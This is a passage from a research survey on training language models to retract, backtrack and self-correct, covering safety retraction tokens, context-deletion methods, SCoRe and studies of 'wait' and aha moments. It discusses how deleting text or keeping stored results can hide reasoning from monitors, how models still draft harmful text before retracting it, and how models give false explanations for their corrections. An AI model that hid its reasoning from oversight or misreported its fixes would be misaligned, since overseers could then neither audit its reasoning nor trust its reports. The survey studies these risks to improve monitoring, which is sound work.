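The mathematics scores were misleading. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, a later paper by mostly the same team, used a stronger model to judge chat answers from a model trained on the earlier kind of data against those from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The model trained to backtrack won only 28.2% of the comparisons. The paper attributes this to the generic, low-quality questions and answers in the data, and to the safe continuations, which were all written by a single model and may not resemble what the model in training would have written.

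The new data starts with good answers that the model wrote, before this training, to questions from sources such as chat datasets. The researchers then insert a harmful passage at a random point where it fits the context. Since they have the original answer, they know exactly how many tokens to remove, and the correct continuation is already in the model's own style. With this data the win rate was 49.4%, almost even, so the earlier loss of quality came from the data, not from backtracking itself.

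The correction is also about 73 tokens shorter, because it states the category of violation and the number of tokens to remove instead of copying out the passage. The removal affects only what the user receives, and the model continues from a context that still contains the violation. The software holds back a small buffer of output, cuts the stated number of tokens from it and sends the text that follows. If the faulty passage is longer than the buffer, the user may already have seen part of it.

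After supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 examples, reinforcement learning trains the model on its own mistakes. A second model, called the critic, evaluates the whole output, including any retracted passage, to determine the reward.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer and retracts nothing | +1 |
| Writes a violation and leaves it in place | −1 |
| Retracts a violation and continues well | +1 |
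| Retracts a violation but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Retracts a harmless passage | −0.5 |

With these values, retracting is the better choice when the probability $p$ that the latest passage is a violation is above 3/7, or about 43%. This assumes that the model always continues well after a justified retraction, so that retracting earns $p - 0.5(1-p)$ on average and carrying on earns $(1-p) - p$. Unlike the preference pairs for the reset token, this reward penalizes a needless retraction even if the new text is safe. The paper does not report how often the model still retracted needlessly after training.

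Replacing a harmful draft with a safe answer gets the same reward as answering safely from the start, so the model has little incentive to avoid the harmful draft. An ablation suggests that it mostly did not learn to avoid such drafts. On a set of harmful queries, the ordinary model gave unsafe answers 24% of the time and the fully trained model 1%, but the trained model's rate rose to 18% when the researchers blocked its retraction tokens. Most of the improvement therefore came from retraction, though the 18% figure may overstate its share because blocking the tokens also forces the model to continue past the point where it would have stopped.

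In all five Gemma and Llama models in the main test, the unsafe rate on these queries was 1% to 2%, compared with 14% to 17% after fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning made little difference when the test inserted harmful text partway through an answer. Fine-tuning alone had already cut the unsafe rate there from 68% or more to between 3% and 6%. Other attacks, including one that tried to suppress the retraction tokens, succeeded less than 5% of the time.

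Scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within 0.3 points of the original models. This is less reassuring than it appears, because similar benchmarks had not shown the damage from the earlier data. The paper reports the more sensitive chat comparison for the new training data, but not for the final models after reinforcement learning.

### Deleting text from the model's own context

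In all three safety methods, the retracted text stays in the model's context. Other systems remove text from the context, mainly to save memory and to stop dead ends from interfering with later reasoning.

In *Free()*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) added a small set of extra weights to a reasoning model. After every 5,000 tokens, the software switches these weights on. The model then stops working on the problem and lists passages of its trace to delete, identifying each by its opening and closing words. A program removes the passages, the software switches the weights off, and the model resumes from the shorter trace.

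To build training data, Zheng and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose about 8,000 deletions in 1,000 mathematical traces. They ran eight continuations with each passage in place and eight without it, and kept a deletion only if accuracy did not fall. This left 6,648 examples. On six hard benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 44.2% to 48.1% for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters and from 69.2% to 70.5% for one with 235 billion. Without the extra training, asking the smaller model to prune its own trace raised accuracy by only 1.5 points.

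On some problems, the larger model normally wrote more than 80,000 tokens and never reached the right answer. With deletion, it solved about 50% of them according to the paper's abstract but 28% according to its conclusion, and the sample was small. On one benchmark, deletion also cut the memory needed for stored context by about 45% but made each problem take 56% longer.

The method is likely to remove passages where the model visibly reverses itself. Gemini's instructions listed "corrected errors, or superseded lines of reasoning" among the things to delete. In a printed example, the trained model removes a passage of its own trace where it says it may have made a mistake and writes "Wait, let me check again." The filter on the training data checked only whether deletion reduced accuracy, so it could allow the deletion of a passage that was useless for solving the problem but was the one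 a monitor most needed to read.

In *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) split a million mathematical traces at expressions that signal a reversal, such as "Wait" and "Hmm", and had a larger model summarize the conclusion of each piece. A model trained on the result alternates between an attempt and a short outcome, and the software deletes each attempt as soon as its outcome is complete. This cuts the context by about 85%, but average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 73.6% to 67.2%. Sarwar and colleagues attribute the loss partly to splits that fall in the middle of a step and to summaries that miss the step's conclusion, since the model cannot go back to the deleted attempt to recover what is missing.

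A deleted attempt can still affect what the model writes. The software keeps the intermediate results that the network computed for the outcome while the attempt was visible. Sarwar and colleagues point out that these results preserve some information from the attempt. In the pens example, the attempt might contain the wrong product 158, a "wait" and the correction, while the outcome contains only "14 × 12 = 168". Later tokens could draw on stored results shaped by the whole attempt, but a monitor reading the remaining text would see one correct equation.

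Zheng and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments. After each deletion, their software recomputes the stored results for everything after the deleted passage, so the passage can influence later reasoning only through the words that remain. Keeping the old results is harder to audit, but it worked almost as well in small pilot experiments, and the researchers estimate that it would reduce the added delay from 56% to about 20%.

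Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Canvas-of-Thought*, achieved a similar effect without training, using prompts and software around GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model works on a diagram stored as a web page and can insert, modify, replace or delete its elements. At each step, the model writes a thought and performs one action. The software then discards the thought and keeps the list of actions. A second model compares the resulting picture with the original image and reports any mismatch.

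On RBench-V, a test of visual reasoning, GPT-5 scored 17.4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 26.9% with the canvas and 32.4% with the canvas and the second model. Gemini improved only from 30.0% to 31.5%, a slightly smaller gain than with a method that lets it use external tools. The canvas method allowed up to six rounds per problem, while ordinary reasoning had one, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. A monitor reading the saved actions would see that the model had moved a point in the diagram, but the reason for the move would be gone.

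### What a log would contain

The three safety methods withhold retracted text from the user but leave it in the raw output, so a developer only has to save it. Systems that delete text from the context need to copy each passage before removing it and record when they removed it. Without the time of removal, a monitor cannot tell which text the model could still see at a later step. Diab urges researchers who build editing models to treat "edit provenance", the record of what changed, as a central concern.

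A log of retractions would be a labelled record of what the model nearly told the user, which the finished answers would not show. The reset token marks everything before it as rejected. Span replacement names the policy and repeats the offending words, and the step-back command gives the category and exact length of the violation. A monitor would not have to search for harmful drafts, and a developer could count which requests most often produce them. The ablation with blocked retraction tokens suggests that the model still often drafts harmful text before giving a safe answer.

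The labels come from the model itself, however, and some are wrong. If nine resets in ten discard a safe draft, a monitor that treats every reset as evidence of harm will usually be wrong. Some drafts are also too short to reveal much. In one printed example, the model wrote only "Sure" before the reset, which suggests that it was about to comply but doesn't show what it would have written.

The absence of a label isn't reliable evidence that text is harmless either. Llama reset in 36.5% of cases under the attack designed to suppress the reset token, compared with at least 69% under the other three attacks. A log of marked retractions alone would miss harmful text the model didn't mark.

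None of the papers on these safety and context-deletion methods tests whether a monitor does better with the discarded text. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* comes closest by checking its critic, which was 97.6% to 98% accurate on 100 hand-made examples. The paper divides all 100 by the severity of the violation, so the set apparently included no harmless answers and could not measure false alarms. The check also did not test how well the critic judged retracted passages, although the reward depends on that judgment.

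*Self-ReSET* (2026) trains reasoning models to recover from unsafe reasoning. Because the earlier text remains in the trace, a guard model can identify the traces that became unsafe, and the recovery rate can be measured as the share of those that still end in a safe answer. This rate was substantially higher after the training than for the original models or those trained with competing methods.

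## Training models to check and revise in plain text

A model can revise in ordinary words without an undo token or special software, but it has to learn what a correction looks like and when to make one. Most written text contains few examples of corrections, because authors publish the finished solution and leave out the false starts.

### Learning from searches that include dead ends

One remedy is to include the false starts in the training data. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) does this for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player can reach 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 in three steps: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, and 98 − 80 = 18. A program can search for these steps depth first, or breadth first, which explores several lines side by side.

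Gandhi and colleagues ran 12 variants of these searches on 500,000 puzzles and wrote out every step as text, including dead ends. Backtracking appears as a line such as "Moving to Node #0,4", followed by the numbers available at that point. About 57% of the searches reached the target, and they kept the failed ones in the data.

A transformer with 250 million parameters, trained from scratch on the searches, solved 51.27% of new puzzles. An identical one trained on 500,000 correct solutions with no searching solved 25.73%. The first model did better even though the searches contained only about 285,000 correct solutions.

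This training taught the model to reproduce wrong branches as well as the backtracking that followed them, but did not reward repair itself. The safety methods that delete text, by contrast, leave the bad passage out of the loss. Backtracking here still changes the model's calculations, which use a different set of numbers each time it leaves a branch. A reader can also check whether the abandoned branch had failed.

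A further round of training did reward success. In one version, Gandhi and colleagues sampled solutions from the model, kept the correct ones and retrained the model on them. In another, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded searches for being correct and short. Each version raised accuracy by about 5 or 6 points. The improved models also solved about 4% of a set of puzzles that none of the 12 search programs could solve, so they were no longer only copying those programs.

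### One long search or many short attempts

The comparison in *Stream of Search* was uneven because one model could try many solution paths in one response, while the other wrote down only one. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation. A model trained on depth-first searches used it for one long search, while a model trained only on correct solutions used it for many independent attempts and succeeded if any of them was right. That scoring rule suits puzzles, where answers are easy to check, but not tasks where nobody can tell which attempt is good.

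Qin and colleagues trained small models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku, and tested them on 200 new puzzles. Independent attempts beat backtracking at every compute budget on Countdown, but backtracking did better on hard Sudoku boards, which had only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

Part of the explanation is that attention computation grows with the square of the text's length, so one text of 4,000 tokens needs four times as much as four texts of 1,000 combined. Imitation also limits the model to the quality of the search it copies. The Countdown program solved only 57% of its puzzles, and the model repeated the program's detours. Making the backtracking model larger, up to 144 million parameters, did not help. The Sudoku program solved nearly all its boards, and there larger models kept improving. Qin and colleagues also point to the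 depth of the search. An independent attempt at a Sudoku board has to fill about 60 cells without a mistake, so small error rates compound.

Having to write out every step also handicapped the Countdown model. When Qin and colleagues trained it on searches with one intermediate step left out, it did about as well as the model making independent attempts. It had apparently learned to do the missing step internally. This saves tokens but leaves a monitor with one fewer step to read.

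After outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the Countdown test puzzles, more than the program it had imitated, and its searches became less like that program's. This brought it roughly level with the other model before that model had reinforcement learning. The same training made the other model much better at a single attempt, solving 82 of the 200 puzzles the first time, but its attempts became so alike that extra ones added little.

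### Rewarding the correction itself

A more direct approach is to reward a model for turning a wrong answer into a right one. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, a Google DeepMind method that does this over two attempts. After the first attempt, the model is told that there might be an error and asked to correct any it finds, but it isn't told whether the answer was wrong. In one example from the paper, the model is asked for the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first calculates the product, 192, but wrongly gives the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaces the 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying and gets the correct answer, 3.

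Without special training, the instruction lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 11.2 points, because the model changed far more right answers to wrong ones ("spoiled") than wrong answers to right ones ("repaired"). The table lists both as shares of all problems.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MATH, Gemini 1.5 Flash** | | | | |
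| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| **HumanEval (programming), Gemini 1.0 Pro** | | | | |
| None | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
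| SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

Fine-tuning on corrections failed in several ways. When every example turned a wrong answer into a right one, the model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Examples in which a right answer stayed right mostly fixed this, but the model then corrected fewer wrong answers. Adding such examples to the paired data produced a model that no longer changed right answers to wrong ones but also corrected no wrong answers.

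Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. One is that the trained model makes different mistakes from those in its training examples. Fine-tuning on pairs raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing programs written by another model from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the fine-tuned model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. This resembles the blind spot in which models correct a user's mistake but not their own.

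The other cause, called behavior collapse, also affected ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward either by correcting a bad first answer or by giving its best answer first and repeating it. The second strategy is easier to learn, but it doesn't teach the model to correct itself.

SCoRe has two stages to prevent this. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the two attempts, and let $r$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first stage maximizes

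$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(y_2)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

The second term measures how far the model's first attempts at problem $x$ have moved from those of the original model, and a large $\beta$ keeps the two close. The model can then gain reward only by improving its second attempt. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of $\alpha\,(r(y_2) - r(y_1))$ to the second attempt's reward, with $\alpha$ ideally above 1. The bonus is positive when the model corrects a wrong answer and negative by the same amount when it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

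Over both attempts, two right answers earn a total reward of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns $1 + \alpha$, which is more. If the bonus also counted toward the first attempt, training could favor making a mistake in order to fix it. The results show little sign of this, as first-attempt accuracy rose by 7.4 points on MATH and fell by only 1.3 on HumanEval.

Before SCoRe training, the model's accuracy on MATH fell by 11.2 points from the first attempt to the second. After training, it rose by 4.4 points, and the 15.6-point difference is the paper's headline gain. Of that gain, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. On MATH, then, SCoRe mainly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. On HumanEval, by contrast, correcting more wrong answers accounted for 7.3 of the 9.2 points gained.

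SCoRe rewards real repair more directly than imitation does, because its bonus depends on changing a wrong answer to a right one. The bonus still depends only on the final answers, so a model could misdescribe its error and receive the full bonus. SCoRe also trains the model to correct itself when instructed, which is easier to arrange than training it to stop itself partway through an answer.

### Flagging and fixing single steps

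*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (August 2026) moves correction into the solution itself. Each step is an ordinary solution step, an error-detection step that flags an error in the previous step, or a corrected step that replaces the flagged one. Training uses preference pairs, as in the reset method.

The first stage teaches the model to prefer a correct next step to an incorrect one. The second puts a wrong step in the context and teaches the model to flag and fix it instead of building on it. In the pens example, the context would contain "14 × 12 = 158". The preferred continuation would be "Wait, this doesn't seem right" followed by the correct product, and the rejected one would be "158 + 35 = 193". As in the safety methods, the model isn't trained to produce the wrong step, which appears only in the context.

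The flags in the 8,416 training examples come from a list of 16 stock phrases, such as "Does this make sense? Let's rethink this." A variant adds GPT-4o's explanation of the error. The fix has to be correct, so the training rewards a real repair. But every flag follows a wrong step, so the examples don't train the model to avoid flagging correct steps.

The method raised accuracy on MATH by an average of 1.11 points across seven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, or by 1.36 with explanations. An existing method that is essentially the first stage alone raised it by 0.9, so most of the gain on MATH came from learning to take better steps rather than to correct bad ones. The correction stage contributed more on some university-level problems. One Qwen2 model rose from 15.8% to 23.9% on these with the full method and stayed at 15.8% with the first stage alone, though the test has only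 272 problems.

The printed examples show that the model can flag an error without correctly identifying it. One problem asks what percentage of an eight-hour day a custodian spends cleaning, given 20 hours of cleaning over five days. The trained model gets 250%, blames the multiplication by 100, and gets 250% again. It notices only later that it should have divided by the 40 hours in five working days, which gives 50%. In another example, the model looks for the largest possible sum of the squares of four nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. It concludes that the answer is 1/4, says that the previous step is incorrect, and switches to 1. The new answer is correct, but the model took it from an upper bound that it had derived from an inequality pointing the other way, and it never showed that any numbers reach the bound. The paper presents this as a successful correction. Both final answers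 would score as correct, but the reasons the model gives for its revisions are unreliable.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R*, train a model to check and correct its own work. They fine-tune it on examples of both, then use reinforcement learning that rewards individual steps and final answers. In the August paper's comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the S2R model flagged 54.6% of its wrong steps, while the new method with explanations flagged 35.9%. But the S2R model scored 48.7% on MATH, below both the new method (51.7%) and the original Llama (50.4%). *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* suggests that fine-tuned models follow correction templates too readily. It does not report a false-alarm rate, which would test that explanation.

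### Rewarding only the final answer

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had no correction target, so any effect it had on backtracking was indirect. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* notes that the model's developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base.

The algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), scores each response against the others in its group. If response $i$ has reward $R_i$, every token in it receives the same score:

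$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Suppose two responses out of eight are correct. Each token in the correct responses gets a score of about +1.73, and each token in the other six gets about −0.58, whether or not it affected the answer. Over many samples, a behavior becomes more common if responses that contain it succeed more often than others. This favors useful reversals on average, but does little to reduce useless ones that occur alongside them.

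*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length. Each token in a wrong response of 4,000 tokens therefore receives a quarter of the penalty it would in a wrong response of 1,000, so training can make wrong responses longer without improving the reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that this bias may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training, which people often took as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Removing both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation stopped wrong responses from growing steadily longer, without reducing accuracy.

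### Whether reinforcement learning creates backtracking

In the most famous case, the "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the evidence suggests that rewarding correct answers amplified existing backtracking rather than creating it. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek had started from, and found that it already wrote reflections such as "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often, though not necessarily with higher accuracy.

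Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They examined 18 runs of reinforcement learning applied directly to base models that almost never used the word. Accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, but it wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. The exception, a 4-billion-parameter model, reached 0.29 per 1,000, possibly because its pretraining data contained reasoning traces.

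Models picked up the word much more reliably from training data. Of 14 models whose base models lacked it, 13 began using it after fine-tuning on reasoning traces. The developers of OLMo-3 released checkpoints from each stage of its training, so Kou and colleagues could see when the change happened. The word appeared about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later phase whose data included reasoning traces.

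The effect of reinforcement learning on an inherited "wait" depended on the recipe. The developers' own run on OLMo-3 raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. Kou and colleagues ran another recipe for 400 steps from the same base, and the rate fell slightly. They also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 traces to teach it to write "wait", then applied their recipe. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6% while the word disappeared completely, so the reward evidently did not depend on it. A control with a higher limit on response length gave nearly the same result, so the limit does not explain the disappearance.

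Kou and colleagues then tested how reliably "wait" signals an error. They gave OLMo-3 the start of a correct solution, or the same text with an arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. After the developers' reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 73.7% of the errors, up from 47.1%, and 25.4% of the error-free texts, up from 19.9%. The model therefore flagged many more of the errors, but each "wait" became only slightly better evidence of one. If one text in ten contained an error, the chance that a "wait" pointed to a real one would rise from about 21% to 24%.

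These counts do not establish where the behavior comes from, because a model can reconsider without saying "wait". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes one replication of DeepSeek's training in which the model corrected itself in complex ways but never adopted the "Wait, wait" phrasing.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked at behavior instead. They trained two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked more often than Llama did. Kou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models almost never wrote "wait", which is consistent with this result if Qwen was backtracking without using that word.

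Gandhi and colleagues then primed Llama by fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These solutions contained backtracking, either alone or combined with habits such as verification and setting subgoals. After the same reinforcement learning, the primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Extra tokens alone were not enough, since priming with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text of the same length, left Llama at 30% to 35%.

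Llama improved just as much when all its priming examples ended in wrong answers. These examples taught the model a form of reasoning but never showed it leading to a right answer. The model learned to use that form productively during reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. When the examples included all the habits, backtracking and verification increased during reinforcement learning, while setting subgoals and working backward from the target declined.

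It is less clear that backtracking was what mattered, because every set of meaningful examples contained it and the controls had no meaningful reasoning at all. Examples of straightforward Countdown reasoning without backtracking would have been a better control. The measurements also relied on GPT-4o-mini to identify the habits, and such judgments can mislead. When Kou and colleagues had people label 60 sentences from OLMo-3, the estimated share of genuine revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning. One AI judge's labels for the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, though a second AI judge's labels tracked the human ones.

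Current evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies or suppresses habits a model learned from its training data. It can also improve how the model uses those habits, as when the Countdown models of Qin and colleagues outperformed the program they had copied. The evidence is weakest for the largest models, since the reinforcement learning runs that Kou and colleagues studied stopped at 32 billion parameters. Those runs also covered only mathematics.

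Reinforcement learning can also make checking less visible without ending it. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures. A count of verbal checks would fall even though the search continued. A monitor could still see the failed attempts, but would have to work out why the model abandoned each one.

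### A style that depends on the first word

Training data can contain examples of backtracking without teaching a model when to backtrack. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) studied models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on a mixture of responses from DeepSeek-R1, which contained backtracking, and responses from DeepSeek-V3, which went straight to the answer.

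The first word of a response often determined which of the two styles the trained models used. When Nguyen and colleagues made a response begin with "Okay" or "Alright", the model tended to check and reconsider, and it wrote more and did better on mathematics. When the response began with "To", the model usually reasoned without going back. Without a forced first word, it often used the wrong style for the question. On sums such as 6 + 3 in base 7, it usually skipped the checking, and starting with "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%. On questions about capital cities, it reasoned at length and did worse than when it began with "To".

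Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to training on unexplained choices. A training example shows which style its author used but not why, so the model learns to base the choice on whatever cue is available. They tested the idea on a simpler task, in which very small models had to follow a chain of calculations that branched near the start. The training solutions showed the correct branch but gave no reason for choosing it. As training went on, the models became highly confident in their choice of branch, whether right or wrong. Their accuracy on a single attempt improved, but the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed eventually fell. When the solutions instead worked backward from the target, the models didn't have to choose a branch, and the problem disappeared.

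A second experiment, on school mathematics, varied how the styles were mixed in training data that was half ordinary prose and half computer code. The models again lost variety when each problem appeared in only one style, but their performance over many attempts stayed nearly stable when each problem appeared in both. The link to mixed data in DeepSeek's models is inferred from these experiments, since Nguyen and colleagues did not retrain those models on a different mixture.

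The alternative style remains available after training. In the small models, starting responses with different likely first words recovered much of the lost variety. A monitor can therefore infer less from a trace with no reversals. The model may have had no reason to reconsider, or its response may have started with a word, such as "To", that led to a style without reversals.

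## Counting visible reversals and their effect on accuracy

The obvious way to judge the value of visible reversals is to count them and compare the accuracy of traces with and without them. Published counts vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things.

### What counts as a reversal

The simplest way to count visible reversals is to search for words that signal them. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, did this with models that predict the products of chemical reactions, using a fixed list of phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively". They call the count a surface measure, and their results support this. Qwen3-8B used at least one of the phrases in every trace but predicted only 1.2% of the products correctly. After fine-tuning on another model's traces, it used them in 13% of traces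 and predicted 31.0% of the products correctly. When they asked the fine-tuned model to consider alternatives, the phrases became about 2.4 times as common, but accuracy did not improve.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) uses a stricter method. Software first looks for an expression of reconsideration, and a second model, GPT-4o, then decides whether the model that wrote the text materially changed its plan, which the paper calls a shift. The instructions for human checkers excluded small arithmetic fixes, so the "wait" in the pens example, which only corrects a product, would not count. On 20 traces, GPT-4o matched the majority of the human checkers 90% of the time. Pairs of checkers agreed only 70% of the time on average, which suggests that the category is hard to apply.

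*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead labels the structure of the text. It divides a trace into steps of a sentence or less, gives each step a role, and marks its links to earlier steps. A step may start a check of an earlier one, express doubt about it, or contradict and replace it. Human annotators agreed closely on both roles and links. Language models then labeled 1,260 traces. They were less reliable, with an F1 score of 0.65 for links against the human labels (1 would be a perfect match).

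By this method, reasoning models check a recent step an average of 19.1 times per trace. Yet d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found a shift in only two or three of 500 traces from DeepSeek-R1, one of the models Lee and colleagues studied. The two studies used different problems, and d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's software cut each trace to 4,096 characters before passing it to GPT-4o. That could hide shifts in a long trace. But much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted, since a quick recheck is not a change of plan.

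Structural labels also describe how a person reads the text, which may differ from how the model used it. Lee and colleagues compared their links with an existing measure that hides one step from the model and records how much its predictions for a later step change. That measure predicted the links about as well as picking the nearest earlier steps did.

### A million traces with few changes of plan

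d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro wanted to know whether "aha moments" like the one in DeepSeek-R1-Zero improve answers. They trained three small models with GRPO, saved copies every 50 steps, and sampled eight responses per problem from each copy at four temperatures, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, worked on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles around a crowded grid. The other two worked only on mathematics. Of more than a million traces, 6.31% contained a shift. Those traces were correct 6.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% for the rest.

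The last column of the table gives their estimate of the difference a shift makes when the problem is the same.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Correct with a shift | Correct without | Difference on the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% | −8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 20.1% | 9.6% | +3.3 points, not significant |
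| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Near zero |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 28.2% | 66.1% | −8.3 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 28.2% | 45.7% | −5.3 points |

The pooled comparison is misleading because Rush Hour made up about 83% of the smallest model's shifted traces, and the model almost never solved that puzzle, with or without a shift. Across all three tasks, the model was correct in 2.6% of traces with a shift and 16.4% of traces without one, more than a sixfold difference. When Rush Hour is excluded, the figures are about 15% and 28%, less than a twofold difference.

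Holding the problem constant reduces the smallest model's accuracy penalty in mathematics from about 18 points to 8. Even the smaller figure is unstable, since separate estimates at each temperature all showed a penalty but ranged from 0.3 to 6.2 points.

The crossword result comes from about 1,000 shifted traces on 130 clues, and a difference of that size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. At temperature zero, shifted traces did 28 points better than the others before any adjustment for the clue, but at the highest temperature they did 4.5 points worse. The shifts were also partly prompted, because the crossword prompt included an instruction to start again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a check failed, along with a worked example of an abandoned attempt.

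d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also looked for "aha moments" in a stricter sense. The model had to have failed a problem at all earlier stages of training and rarely shifted on it, and its shifted traces then had to beat its average on that problem. Depending on temperature, between 0.05% and 0.57% of the combinations of a math problem and a stage of training passed their best version of this test. Part of this rarity comes from the sampling. With eight responses per problem and shifts in about 2% of them, at most about one combination in six could contain a shifted trace at all.

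These results may not carry over to larger reasoning models. The three models had at most 8 billion parameters and were trained for at most 1,000 steps, and the smallest gained only 4 points in mathematics during training. The math prompt also limited responses to 750 tokens, whereas Qwen3-8B writes an average of 5,755 tokens on the same 500 problems. Kou and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning applied directly to base models rarely produces "wait", so shifts might well be rare here for the same reason.

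### Hard problems and runs in trouble

Differences in problem difficulty alone can make reversals look harmful. Suppose a model produces 100 traces on easy problems, of which 90% are correct and 10% contain a reversal, and 100 on hard problems, of which 20% are correct and 50% contain a reversal. If reversals had no effect on accuracy, 19 of the 60 traces with a reversal would be correct (32%), compared with 91 of the 140 without one (65%). Even if each reversal on a hard problem raised the chance of success from 20% to 30%, only 40% of the traces with a reversal would be correct.

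Comparing traces on the same problem removes this effect, but not differences between runs. After a wrong turn, the model has more to reconsider and is more likely to fail, whether or not it reconsiders. The remaining 8 points in mathematics could come entirely from runs that had already taken a wrong turn.

The bias can also go the other way, because some kinds of reflection are more common on easy problems. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label individual steps in traces from four reasoning models. Often a third or more of the steps reflected on the model's own reasoning, and the share was highest on MATH problems, which are easier than those from the AIME, a hard American competition. The paper also separated rechecks of earlier results from changes of strategy. In Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up 40% to 58% of the reflective steps, with larger shares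 on the easier tests. Counting every recheck therefore gives more weight to easy problems and can make reflection look useful, while counting changes of strategy, as *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* does, probably gives more weight to hard ones.

### Making a model reconsider

An experiment can avoid this problem by making the model reconsider even when it would not have done so on its own. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried each model a second time with a remark such as "Wait, something is not right, we need to reconsider." The last two columns below are calculated from their counts of answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

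| Model, mathematics | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

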